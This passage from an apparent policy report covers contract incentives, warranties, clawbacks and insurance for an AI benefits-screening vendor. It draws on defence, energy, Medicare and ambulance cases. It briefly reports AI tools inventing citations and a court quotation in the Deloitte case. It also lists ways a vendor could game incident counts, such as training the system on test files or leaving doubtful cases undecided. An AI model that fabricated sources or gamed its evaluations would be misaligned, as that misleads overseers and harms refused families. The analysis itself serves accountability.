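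In February 2014 there was a fire at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the department's underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico, and later that month a drum ruptured and released radiation. The Department of Energy's *FY14 Fee Determination Scorecard* shows what happened to the fee of the plant's contractor, Nuclear Waste Partnership:

| Step | Fee |
|---|---|
| Most it could have earned in the year | $8,192,895 |
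| Earned before the safety cuts | $1,425,750 |
| After a 25 percent cut | $1,069,312 |
| After earning some back by completing two of five recovery tasks | $1,122,531 |
| After a further 50 percent cut | $561,266 |

Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, reports that the department classed the fire as a second-degree failure and that 25 percent was the largest cut the contract allowed for such a failure. The contractor could earn back up to half of that cut, which gave it a reason to repair the damage.

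The contractor lost about $864,000 under the clause itself and far more, about $6.8 million, before the clause applied. Of that $6.8 million, about $2.5 million was for missed maintenance targets and about $2.3 million was for disposing of too little waste in a year when the plant was shut for eight months. The rest came from a missed $1 million reinvestment target and middling ratings. A percentage cut in earned fees takes less from a contractor that has already done badly, so the benefits agency should base its percentages on the fee available at the start of the year. On the same scorecard, the contractor earned $256,028 for a "Satisfactory" rating in safety, health and environmental performance for the year. It got credit for its response after the accidents, but a rating that lenient would not deter a vendor.

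The department was harsher with the consortium that ran Los Alamos, where workers had packed the ruptured drum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015), the department found a first-degree failure and cut the consortium's fee to $6.25 million from a possible $63.4 million. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2014), an advocacy group, reported that the department also refused a one-year extension that had been close to automatic and withdrew one it had already granted. At 2014 rates, each year could have earned the consortium another $63 million, so the lost extensions may have cost it more than the fee cut.

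Even this penalty was small compared with the cost of the accident, which the newspaper estimated would approach $1 billion, about 17 times the cut. James Conca, a nuclear waste consultant, objected that one person's mistake had cost the whole laboratory its profit and that the cut fixed nothing. His objection has some force if the error was isolated, but less if the consortium chose how many checks could catch such a mistake before a drum was sealed, which is the choice the clause is meant to influence.

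There is little evidence on whether such cuts make sites safer. The Department of Energy used the clause again on Nuclear Waste Partnership after a machine crushed a worker's hand in May 2021 and parts of two fingers had to be amputated. Department of Energy (2022) found that the company had not checked new waste transporters for places where moving parts could trap a hand, and the department withheld $889,423. The 2014 cuts had therefore not produced reliable hazard checks by 2021, although we can't know how the company would have behaved without them.

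For worker safety violations, the cut also replaces a fine. According to the department's rule on *Worker safety and health*, federal law lets the department seek a civil penalty or a fee reduction, but not both. In a 2024 case, the department's nuclear weapons agency calculated a base penalty of $1,020,000 but proposed no penalty because it had already withheld $1,056,544 in award fee (NNSA, 2024). The contractor lost about as much as it would have under the base penalty. Under the sizing rule, an agency should count only the money that a new fee puts at risk beyond existing penalties.

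### The Defense Department's injury clause

The Defense Department's version applies only in extreme cases. *Award Fee Reduction or Denial for Jeopardizing the Health or Safety* (2011) lets the government cut, deny, or recover an award fee when a contractor or its subcontractor causes the death or permanent disability of government personnel. The contractor must have acted with gross negligence or reckless disregard for the personnel's safety, and this requires a formal finding, such as a criminal conviction, a civil judgment that leads to a payment of at least $5,000, or a settlement in which the contractor admits fault. For contractors outside the reach of US courts, the Secretary of Defense can make the finding after an investigation.

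The *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026), from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), still requires every award-fee plan to include a review of such conduct. The contracting officer must consider cutting the fee but does not have to cut it.

Although the whole award fee is at risk, the clause probably gives a contractor little reason to do everyday safety work. A careless contractor might go years without a death, and after one the government would still have to prove gross negligence. If skipping the work raised the yearly chance of losing a $10 million fee by one-tenth of a percentage point, the clause would give the contractor reason to spend only $10,000 a year on it. The clause also protects only government personnel. The same wording in an AI contract would not cover a family refused benefits, and most vendors'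 mistakes would not amount to recklessness. The Energy Department's approach, which makes smaller cuts for less serious failures, is a better model for the benefits agency's critical incidents.

### Award fees that did not depend on results

Both safety clauses assume that a contractor can lose its fee, but the defence record gives reason to doubt this. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) examined award fees, which suit work for which officials cannot set objective targets, and incentive fees, which depend on such targets. GAO later told Congress that the Department of Defense had paid an estimated $8 billion in award fees on the contracts it studied, whether results fell short of expectations or exceeded them. It blamed officials for judging contractors on criteria with little connection to cost, schedule or capability, paying much of the fee for merely acceptable work, and giving contractors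 a second chance at fees they had failed to earn. The department had no data to test its belief that the fees improved performance.

Under the sizing rule, each habit narrows the gap between a careful and a careless contractor's chances of losing the fee. If both get most of the fee, a pool of any size gives them no incentive to be careful.

Some reforms followed. According to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*, one Air Force contract saved $20 million by ending second chances to earn unpaid fees, and Congress cut one year's Joint Strike Fighter budget by almost $65 million because of unpaid fees the programme had carried forward. Other programmes continued to pay up to 84 percent of the available fee for satisfactory work. Under the Department of War's current rules for cost-plus-award-fee contracts, officials must normally keep at least 40 percent of the award fee for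 the final evaluation, and they may pay award fees only after an end-of-period evaluation. The fee a contractor receives regardless of performance cannot exceed 3 percent of the estimated cost.

The old habits have continued with the F-35, the fighter that the Joint Strike Fighter programme produced. As described earlier, the programme paid on-time fees for deliveries up to 60 days late. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) adds that in 2024 Lockheed Martin delivered all 110 aircraft late, by an average of 238 days. When officials saw that the company would earn almost none of the on-time fee on a later batch, they changed the contract to redirect more than $100 million of the unearned money to software laboratories and more than $100 million to repairs, new hardware and test equipment. That work may have been worth funding, but a contractor that expects such a rescue has less to fear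 from missing a target.

Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engines, did face a penalty for lateness. In 2024 it delivered all 123 engines late, and over three batches penalties cut its fees by more than $10 million. It still earned tens of millions of dollars, because the same contracts paid it for passing quality tests and keeping assembly time down. The benefits agency could make the same mistake by pairing a $500,000 deduction for serious incidents with an $800,000 bonus for speed. The vendor might well choose speed because the bonus is larger than the deduction.

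The programme also withheld about $5 million for each aircraft it accepted without combat capability. It releases part of the money when Lockheed Martin meets specific conditions, such as showing that the weapons work. If that rate applied to all 174 aircraft accepted by May 2025, the total withheld was about $870 million. The withhold is better designed than the on-time fee because the money depends on something the buyer wants, but it could not by itself fix hardware and software that were years behind.

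Readiness fees worked little better. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time the aircraft could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. Between 2020 and 2023 the programme paid Lockheed Martin more than $114 million of about $269 million in fees meant to improve readiness and the supply of parts, according to the Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). Part of the problem was that the company could start earning the fee at readiness levels below what the military services required.

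The other part was attribution. In 19 of 39 performance periods, the two sides raised the recorded readiness rate to allow for causes outside the company's control, such as delays by the military services. GAO estimated that the unadjusted rates would have earned the company about half as much. Such adjustments can be fair, and the benefits agency's shared-fault table makes similar ones. But a table that routinely reduces 18 incidents to 12 can become the main factor in the fee, which is another reason to agree on it before signing.

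The fee pool was also too small for the problem. GAO estimates that the Pentagon's new plan to restore readiness will cost an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal year 2031. The entire four-year pool was $269 million, about 2 percent of that. The comparison is rough because the government must pay for much of the plan, but no contractor would have spent billions of its own money to earn that fee.

Leaving out the incentive did not help either. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the department had paid Lockheed Martin $1.7 billion on a June 2024 support contract without reducing the payment, although readiness was below the military services' minimum requirements. The Inspector General recommended adding incentive measures that match the services' needs. GAO suggested that the department consider penalties, different thresholds or no performance incentives at all.

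### Paying for readiness

The more encouraging defence evidence comes from performance-based logistics, in which the buyer pays a contractor to keep equipment working instead of paying for each part and repair. The Rolls-Royce engine study described earlier is the strongest result that Finkenstadt and Cummins cite for this approach. They also credit Australia's naval contracts with closer cooperation and less attention to paperwork, though they give no figures for ship availability. Pratt & Whitney has met its targets for F-35 engine support since 2022, according to the Marine Corps Times, which does not say how demanding the targets are.

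Engine support and whole-aircraft readiness are both outcomes, and the difference in results probably has a lot to do with how much the contractor controls. A company that makes an engine, stocks its parts and repairs it can do something about most failures. F-35 readiness also depends on the military's own depots and on spare parts that suppliers cannot produce fast enough, so Lockheed Martin could always point to a cause outside its control, often correctly.

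For the benefits agency, the nearest equivalent is the rate of ordinary wrongful refusals in complete and correct files. The vendor controls most of that result, and reviewers can measure it in months. Of $1 million at risk, $600,000 could depend on that rate, $300,000 on the yearly count of serious incidents, and $100,000 on a tiered reduction for critical ones. By the earlier figures, the $600,000 would pay for about $520,000 of safety work, and the $300,000 for about $240,000 if the vendor faced the single threshold. The same testing may lower both rates, in which case the two amounts add up. The $100,000 is too small to deter a disaster, so for critical incidents the agency would have to rely mainly on its power to suspend the system and refuse an extension.

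## Recovering money after a failure

A withhold protects the agency only until the agency pays it out. After that, the agency must recover money from a reluctant vendor. Suppose the bad update described earlier wrongly refuses 40 families in a weekend, and a legal aid clinic uncovers the fault two years later. By then the agency has closed that year's count and released the $1 million withhold. The agency could have four separate rights against the vendor.

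| Right | What triggers it | What the agency must show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The system performs worse than the vendor promised | The shortfall, but not carelessness | The period stated in the contract |
| Indemnity | Someone else claims against the agency | That the claim is of a kind the vendor agreed to cover | Usually as long as people can still bring such claims |
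| Refund | The agency paid for work that fell short of the contract | The shortfall and the price of the affected work | The period stated in the contract, often short |
| Clawback | A later finding shows that the vendor did not achieve a result it was paid for | The corrected result and the overpayment | A look-back period, often of several years |

In this case, the warranty would require the vendor to re-examine every refusal from that weekend, and the indemnity would cover families who sued the agency and won. A refund would return about $55,000, the price of the weekend's roughly 550 applications. If the families went without income for 30 days, the clawback would return the $1 million, because 40 additional serious incidents would take the year's count far above the trigger of 16.

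A warranty helps most by making the agency's claim easier to prove. Without one, the agency may have to show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when the evidence is in the vendor's test records. A warranty also survives acceptance, the point at which a buyer formally approves the work and gives up many of its rights. The Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations (2019) quotes the federal rule that a warranty should give the government a right to have defects corrected for a stated period despite acceptance, and that its benefits must be commensurate with its cost.

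### How the agency collects

The cheapest method is set-off, which means deducting the debt from the vendor's next bills. Those bills come to about $750,000 a month after the withhold, so two of them would cover a $1 million clawback. If the two sides disagree, the vendor has to sue instead of the agency.

Set-off stops working when the contract ends and the agency has no more bills to pay. To cover that period, the agency can arrange an escrow or a bond. In an escrow, a neutral third party holds part of the fee until the claim period is over, which costs the vendor interest, as the withhold does. With a bond, a surety company promises to pay if the vendor does not, and then pursues the vendor. A bond ties up less cash, but the surety will investigate the claim before paying and may dispute it.

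Litigation is the last resort. Indiana needed nine years to win damages from IBM, and the court deducted what the state owed the company from the award.

### A warranty for the screening system

In plain words, the benefits agency's warranty could read as follows.

1. In each contract year, no more than 9 percent of the system's refusals will be wrong. The agency may claim if reviewers find 106 or more wrong refusals in a random sample of 1,000.
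2. No single fault will cause ten or more wrong refusals.
3. These promises cover every version of the system that the vendor runs, including versions that the model developer changed without notice.
4. The promises do not cover errors that the shared-fault table charges wholly to the agency. The vendor must prove from the logs that an error is of this kind.
5. Within ten working days of learning of a breach, the vendor will correct the fault or restore an earlier version. At its own cost, it will re-examine every refusal that the fault may have affected, and it will pay what the agency spends on putting those refusals right.
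6. If the vendor misses that deadline, it will refund the fee for every application that the faulty version handled.
7. The agency may claim for three years after a refusal, even if the contract has ended. If it discovers a fault that it could not reasonably have found earlier, it may reopen that year's count of serious incidents, and the vendor will repay any fee that it did not earn on the corrected count.
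8. The agency may deduct what the vendor owes from later bills, but may not recover the same loss twice. The vendor will keep a $1 million bond in place until the last claim period ends.

The contract includes the second promise because short failures barely change an annual rate. Forty wrong refusals are about 0.1 percent of the 30,000 the agency issues in a year, so the weekend fault would not breach the 9 percent limit on its own.

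Vendors will resist the third term most, because an integrator cannot stop the developer from changing the model. But a warranty that covered only the version tested at signing might not cover the model in use within months. The integrator can limit its exposure with the version tests and pass-through terms described earlier.

The late-claims term also means keeping logs for longer. The annual incident count requires about 20 months of logs, but a three-year warranty requires more than three years, because otherwise the vendor could not prove its exceptions and the agency could not trace the fault. Bidders will charge for that long period of uncertainty, and the agency should ask them to price the warranty separately so that it can see how much they are charging for it.

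### What AI companies promise in their standard terms

The large developers' standard terms offer nothing like this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms in 2025 made customers responsible for judging whether the model's answers were accurate enough for their purpose. Each company capped most of its liability at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. Both agreed to defend customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, but neither offered an indemnity for a wrong decision about a person.

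The cap is a serious problem for integrators. An integrator that pays the developer $600,000 a year for the model could normally recover no more than that amount from the developer, however bad the update was. But it could owe the agency a $1 million clawback, a month's refund of $833,000 and the cost of re-examining thousands of files. It would have to absorb the difference or insure against it.

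Firms that sell professional advice accept broader duties. The Australian Department of Finance's *Panel Head Agreement* (2023), which governs management consultancy for federal agencies, requires a firm to correct its errors and to indemnify the agency against losses caused by the firm's negligence. The firm owes less if the agency contributed to the loss. Liability is still limited, usually under a statutory scheme for accountants, and the firm's warranties cover things like its solvency and licences, not the accuracy of its work. Large consultancies therefore already give the kind of negligence indemnity that an agency might ask of an AI integrator, but a promise about error rates would go further.

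### Weapon warranties that went unclaimed

A strong warranty is worth little if the buyer doesn't use it. In 1984 Congress required the Defense Department to obtain warranties on weapon systems that cost more than $100,000 each or $10 million in total. Contractors had to promise that the weapons matched the design, had no defects in materials or workmanship, and met the essential performance requirements. Congress expected contractors to build more reliable weapons if they risked having to pay for repairs.

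GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996) found records of both the warranty's price and the claims for eight contracts. The government had paid $94 million for those warranties and recovered $5 million. It paid $12 million for the warranty on 72 F-15E fighters and identified 260 possible claims. The contractor accepted 134 of them, worth about $402,000.

Much of the gap came from unfiled claims. Field units wanted aircraft flying again, so they repaired faults at once instead of keeping broken parts for the contractor to inspect. Mechanics also moved parts between aircraft, which could void the warranty. Staff at one Army command filed 537 of 8,567 potential claims. The same command had never won a claim under its "systemic" warranties, which required the government to prove that a defect recurred across a whole fleet or production run.

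Some warranties also set a lower standard than the equipment already met. One guaranteed that F-16s would complete 90 percent of missions reliably, when they already completed 97.2 percent. The programme office had asked for a waiver, but senior officials refused because they thought a front-line fighter should have a warranty. Across the department, officials had requested only 21 waivers in about ten years.

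Few claims might also mean that the warranties worked, because a contractor that fears repair bills may build better weapons. GAO looked for this effect in 20 weapon systems and found no evidence of it, and most of the procurement officials it interviewed did not believe warranties had it. GAO's figure of five cents recovered per dollar may be unusually low. An Army review of 36 expired missile warranties found that they had cost $27.9 million and covered repairs worth $12.5 million, or about 45 cents per dollar, which is still a poor return. Congress repealed the warranty requirement in November 1997, according to Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014).

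GAO's main objection in principle to weapon warranties was that the Defense Department is usually the only buyer. A car maker spreads the cost of its warranty over thousands of customers, but a weapons contractor charges the whole expected cost to the government, which is rich enough to bear the risk itself. This objection is weaker for AI, since an integrator may sell similar systems to many agencies. The one real advantage GAO found was extra time to discover defects after acceptance, which is worth more to a benefits agency because wrongful refusals take months to surface. But caseworkers, like weapons mechanics, have little reason to fill in claim forms. The agency should base claims on the random re-checks it already does, so that no one has to file a report for each error.

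### Paying first and recovering later

Italy has tried refunds on a much larger scale. Since 2006 its medicines agency has made agreements with drug companies under which the health service pays for an expensive drug and the company refunds some or all of the price for patients who do not respond. Doctors record each patient's progress in a national register, and the hospital then claims the refund. Navarria and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Value in Health* that such agreements had returned €121 million of the €3,696 million that the health service paid up to 2012, or about 3 percent.

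That total shows that the right to a refund brought back little money. It doesn't measure how well the drugs worked, because it leaves out patients who didn't respond but for whom no refund was paid. For pirfenidone, a lung disease drug, Italy instead paid the manufacturer only after a patient had benefited.

Medicare, the US health programme for older people, made a similar change with its recovery auditors. These private companies look for incorrect payments to hospitals and doctors and earn a percentage of what they correct. If a hospital appeals and wins, the auditor must return its fee. The trigger for this clawback is clear because a reviewer outside the audit company decides whether the finding stands. The auditors recovered about $3.65 billion in fiscal year 2013.

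Even with the clawback, auditors made huge numbers of findings that hospitals disputed, and appeals took years. In 2014 Medicare offered hospitals 68 percent of the disputed value of certain claims if they dropped their appeals, and paid about $1.3 billion to settle roughly 300,000 of them. An auditor that returns a fee years later loses only the fee, and has had free use of the money in the meantime. For its next round of contracts, Medicare decided to hold the fee until the second of the five appeal stages was over.

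The benefits agency can copy both changes by withholding enough to cover most of what it might later reclaim, and keeping the clawback for harm that appears after the count closes. If a clawback returns only the fee, a vendor has little to lose by keeping quiet about a fault. Adding interest from the date of payment would at least keep the vendor from gaining by delay.

### The Deloitte refund

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, the consulting firm, for about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media, and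 the department learned of them from a journalist.

The department had agreed to let Deloitte use an AI tool to analyse software code. In a letter released by the Australian Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said that its staff had also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to format citations and shorten a summary of the court case. Staff had checked the output but missed some errors. Deloitte told the finance department that it had explained the cause to its client. The client disagreed and wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never mentioned generative AI.

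On 8 September, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment, A$97,587.11. It argued that this payment depended on a final report that met professional quality standards, and noted that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte repaid the money. Deloitte also sent a corrected report. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that staff had not followed its review processes.

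The panel agreement behind the contract gave the department a clear right to have the errors corrected. It also offered an indemnity for negligence, but the department would have had to prove fault and its own loss to claim it. The fee terms do not mention refunds. The department's quickest argument therefore rested on the quality condition for the last payment, and the size of that payment determined the size of the refund. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) complained that Deloitte had returned less than a quarter of the price. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings, so the department still had the review it paid for.

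Recovery was easier in this case than it would be for the benefits agency, because anyone with a library catalogue could check the references and a large firm with many government contracts had its reputation at stake. For the agency to recover money, a wrongly refused family would first have to find out that the system had misread its file, and a small integrator at the end of its only government contract might not care about its reputation.

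The Australian Department of Finance has since added AI terms to its contract templates. Consultants may use only AI systems the agency approves, must check the output, and must keep detailed records of use. These terms govern how consultants work, and the department's notice does not attach a refund or price cut to breaking them. Separately, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency proposed a register that buyers could consult of technology sellers with confirmed serious underperformance, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026).

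### Insurance against AI errors

An insurer can pay when the vendor can't. Some policies cover claims that other people bring against the vendor. Others insure the vendor's warranty and pay if the system misses its promised performance. MKIII, for example, backed the accuracy of its loan model with an insured warranty, according to Armilla AI, which arranges AI cover for underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

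Until recently, most AI risk fell under ordinary business policies that did not mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that most risk from AI agents is still covered this way, but that insurers are starting to exclude it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* (PYMNTS) describes two kinds of exclusion. One is standard wording for general liability policies that excludes injury, property damage and defamation caused by generative AI. The other is a broader "absolute" AI exclusion from the insurer Berkley, for policies that include errors and omissions cover, which pays for professional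 mistakes.

The second kind matters more to the benefits agency, because a wrongful refusal is a professional mistake that costs a family money. An agency may require its vendor to hold professional insurance, as the Australian panel agreement does, and receive a valid certificate for a policy that excludes errors caused by AI systems. It should ask for the policy's exclusions as well as the certificate.

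Specialist insurance policies fill part of the gap. According to FF News, Armilla AI's covers, among other things, other people's financial losses from a model's invented answers, inaccuracy or drift (a decline in performance over time), and violations of AI regulations. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per company in January 2026. That would be ample for the benefits agency's contract, but the limit applies to all of a vendor's claims together, and one fault could produce claims from many customers.

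Insurers worry about the same problem on a larger scale, because three model developers account for more than 80 percent of deployments and one defect could cause losses for thousands of policyholders. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider excluding losses that start with a failure at the model developer, while insurers cannot safely carry them. An integrator whose policy has this exclusion would have no cover for losses from an unannounced model update, which is one of the risks it can least control. The agency should find out who would pay in that case before it signs.

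**Premiums can reward safety** only if insurers can tell safe systems from unsafe ones, and they have little claims history to go on. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend pricing by a system's safeguards and its scores on performance tests, citing nuclear power, where premiums differ by up to about 40 percent. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the recommendation is more about what insurers should do than what they do now. Armilla AI includes an independent assessment of the AI system with each policy, but an assessment can decide who gets cover without changing what they pay.

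Insurance can undo the agency's incentives if its price does not reflect the vendor's safety. On the earlier figures, a vendor at the incident limit expects to lose $49,000 a year of its $1 million withhold, and a vendor at twice the limit expects to lose $843,000. If an insurer covered the whole loss and charged both the same premium, the less safe vendor would gain nothing by improving. Even a 40 percent discount on a premium of $843,000 would save it only $337,000, less than half the original incentive. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly finds, using a formal model, that full cover and no accountability for the provider lead to too little spending on safety. Its remedies include making the policyholder bear part of each loss.

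The agency can avoid the problem by choosing which losses the vendor may insure. Insurance suits the warranty's repair costs and the families' claims, where the agency mainly needs someone able to pay. The contract should forbid the vendor from insuring the withhold, because its purpose is to make the vendor bear the loss.

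## Gaming and hidden incidents

When $1 million depends on the count of serious incidents, the vendor can keep the money by making the system safer or by gaming the count, which means lowering it without making the system safer. Gaming differs from the multitask problem, in which a vendor does the paid work well but neglects the rest, because a vendor that games the count may improve nothing.

### How a count falls while the harm continues

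| What the vendor does | How it could happen at the benefits agency | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses easier cases | The system passes households with irregular earnings to caseworkers | The system's share of hard cases drops, and caseworkers make more errors |
| Reclassifies events | The records show some refusals as withdrawn applications | Withdrawals rise by about as much as refusals fall |
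| Moves harm outside the window | The system leaves doubtful applications undecided, so the 30-day clock never starts | The number of old, undecided cases grows |
| Discourages reports | Refusal letters bury the right to appeal, or engineers lose a bonus when they log a fault | Reports fall, but random re-checks find as many errors as before |
| Tunes the system to the test | The vendor trains the system on the agency's test files | Scores rise on the old test files but not on new ones or live cases |

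Under the contract as drafted so far, a vendor could lower its incident rate by choosing easier cases. Applicants with irregular earnings file 30,000 applications and account for nine of the ten serious incidents. If the system hands 10,000 of those applications to caseworkers, the vendor should average seven incidents instead of ten. Because the contract divides by all applications received, the rate falls from 1 to 0.7 per 10,000, even though the system handles no case better than before. The agency should not forbid these handoffs, since they may be the safest thing the system can do with difficult applications. It should count only the applications the system handled and adjust the limit for how hard they were.

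None of these signs proves gaming. If many families' payments are approved on day 29, someone may be falsifying dates, or staff may be hurrying to help people before the deadline, which is what the agency wants. The agency has to open the files to find out which.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

English ambulance services showed several of these signs at once. From 2001 they had to arrive within eight minutes for 75 percent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. Every UK country eventually adopted the target, but only England used it in public "star ratings", and chief executives whose services got no stars risked losing their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* reports that England met the target and the other countries missed it by large margins.

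Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that inspectors found "corrected" response times in about a third of English ambulance services. Without alteration, the number of responses should fall gradually from minute to minute, but in these services responses bunched just under eight minutes and then dropped sharply. The share of emergency calls logged as life-threatening also ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent across services, too wide a range for differences in patients to explain.

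Bevan and Hood do not show that the whole gain was false. A service that rewrites an 8-minute-40-second response as 7:59 must still have an ambulance close by, and the other UK countries, which had the same target without the ratings, did much worse. Probably the pressure first produced faster ambulances, and some services then altered their records to close the remaining gap.

Other distortions did not require false records. By 2017 the target covered two groups of urgent calls, Red 1 and Red 2, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017). Services sent several vehicles to the same call so that one would arrive in time, and Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that one in four vehicles never reached the patient because controllers stood them down. The remaining calls, called Green, had no national target. NHS England (2017) told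 its board that waits for some Green calls had grown increasingly long, often for elderly and frail patients, and that the public could not see how services performed on these calls.

NHS England replaced the target in 2017 with standards based on clinical need. Ambulance services have consistently missed the new standards since early 2021, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025). If the benefits agency charged only for serious incidents in refused applications, families still waiting for a decision would be overlooked in the same way as Green calls.

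### Medicare's penalty for readmissions

The largest body of evidence on outcome penalties comes from Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Since October 2012 it has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. It first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and the largest possible cut is now 3 percent of a hospital's Medicare payments. Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?* estimates that one extra readmission could cost a hospital five to six times the usual payment of about $10,000 for a stay.

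Readmissions did fall. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, give these raw rates for Medicare patients:

| Condition | 2006 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| Heart failure | 23.0% | 21.4% |
| Pneumonia | 17.4% | 16.5% |

Medicare, however, sets the penalty by comparing each hospital's readmissions with the number expected from its patients' ages, sexes and recorded illnesses. If hospitals record more illnesses, the expected number rises and the adjusted rate falls, even if just as many patients come back.

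According to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, Ibrahim and colleagues studied 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014 and attributed 63 percent of the measured reduction in readmissions to changes in how hospitals coded diagnoses. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39 percent at hospitals subject to the readmission penalty and by 20 percent at the others. The researchers could not say how much of the increase was gaming and how much reflected sicker patients or earlier undercounting.

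Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found a more mundane explanation in a change to the electronic claim form. Until 2011 the form had room for nine or ten diagnoses, and the new version had room for 25. In November 2010, 81 percent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, 70 percent listed eleven or more. Ody and colleagues recalculated the risk scores using only the first nine diagnoses on every claim. After the law passed, the yearly fall in readmissions sped up by 1.04 percentage points when all the codes were used, but by 0.54 points, or 48 percent less, when only nine were used. The remaining fall was proportionally about the same for conditions and hospitals that the penalty did not cover. Either the programme did nothing or it reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as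 much as earlier studies had claimed.

The new form may not be the only reason for the extra diagnoses. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* notes that from 2011 hospitals could earn payments for adopting electronic health records, which may have let them record more about each patient's risk. Other payment schemes at the time also gave hospitals a reason to make patients look sicker on paper.

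The benefits agency could make Medicare's mistake without anyone intending to cheat. If it adds a question about casual work to the application form, more applicants will appear to have irregular earnings, and the case-mix formula will allow the vendor more incidents. Following Ody and colleagues, the agency can score both years using only the facts the old form collected.

Researchers still dispute whether the penalty itself improved care. The most favourable of these studies, Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021), compared hospitals that had more reason to expect a penalty with those that had less. He predicted each hospital's risk from its 2006–07 record, so that a hospital returning to normal after an unusually bad year would not look like a success. Gupta concludes that hospitals' responses to the penalty explain two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. He attributes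 about half of the decrease to better care and the rest to hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted.

Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, argue that most earlier methods cannot isolate the penalty's effect. The penalty is zero up to the expected readmission rate and then rises with each excess readmission, so if it works, hospitals' later behaviour should show a matching bend at that point. They look for this bend and find little effect. Their method would miss a response shared by hospitals on both sides of the bend, so the result does not fully refute Gupta, but it raises doubts about how strongly the penalty drove the change.

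Ziedan and Kaestner also explain why a large penalty might do little. Medicare's payment advisers judged only 11 percent of readmissions preventable, and no single hospital practice reliably prevents them. More than half of hospitals paid a penalty in each of the first five years, and 11 percent never paid one. They estimate that only about a fifth of hospitals faced much doubt about whether they would be penalised. Under the rule for sizing fees, a hospital that will lose the money whether or not it improves has no financial reason to spend money on improving.

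The growth of private Medicare Advantage plans, from 19 percent of enrolment in 2007 to 54 percent in 2025, may now be adding a further distortion. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* points out that healthier people tend to join these plans, and that the penalty is based on the sicker patients who remain. A hospital in an area where the plans are popular may therefore look worse than it is.

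### The dispute over deaths

If hospitals turn away returning patients who need care, some of those patients will die at home. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, looked for this in 8.3 million hospital stays. The 30-day death rate after discharge for heart failure was already rising before Congress passed the law, by 0.27 percentage points between the first two study periods. It rose by 0.49 points after the program was announced and by 0.52 after the penalties began. Deaths after pneumonia also rose faster than before. The increase came mainly from patients who died within 30 days without being readmitted, which is consistent with hospitals wrongly turning patients away. Deaths after heart attacks did not follow this pattern.

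UCLA Health's *Federal policy to reduce re-hospitalizations is linked to increased mortality rates* describes a heart failure registry study that likewise linked the programme to more deaths. But Khera and colleagues, using much the same Medicare data, found no change in the trend when the law passed or when the penalties began. Heart failure deaths after discharge had been rising since 2007. Gupta found fewer deaths among heart attack patients and no meaningful change for the other two conditions.

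Much of the disagreement comes from whether deaths are counted from admission or from discharge. Wadhera and colleagues' main measure leaves out patients who die in hospital. If hospitals save more of the sickest patients, more of them will be discharged alive but still at risk of dying, so deaths after discharge can rise while care improves. When they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead, they found no significant increase associated with the penalties. MedPAC (2018), which advises Congress on Medicare, called the literature on heart failure mixed. The evidence does not show that the programme killed patients, and the measure that starts at admission is better because hospitals cannot change it by moving the date of discharge.

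A benefits contract should likewise start its clocks at events the system doesn't control. In the definition of a serious incident, the 30 days start at refusal, and the system controls when that happens. If they started at the date of application instead, the vendor would gain nothing by leaving a doubtful case undecided.

### Infections that hospitals said patients brought with them

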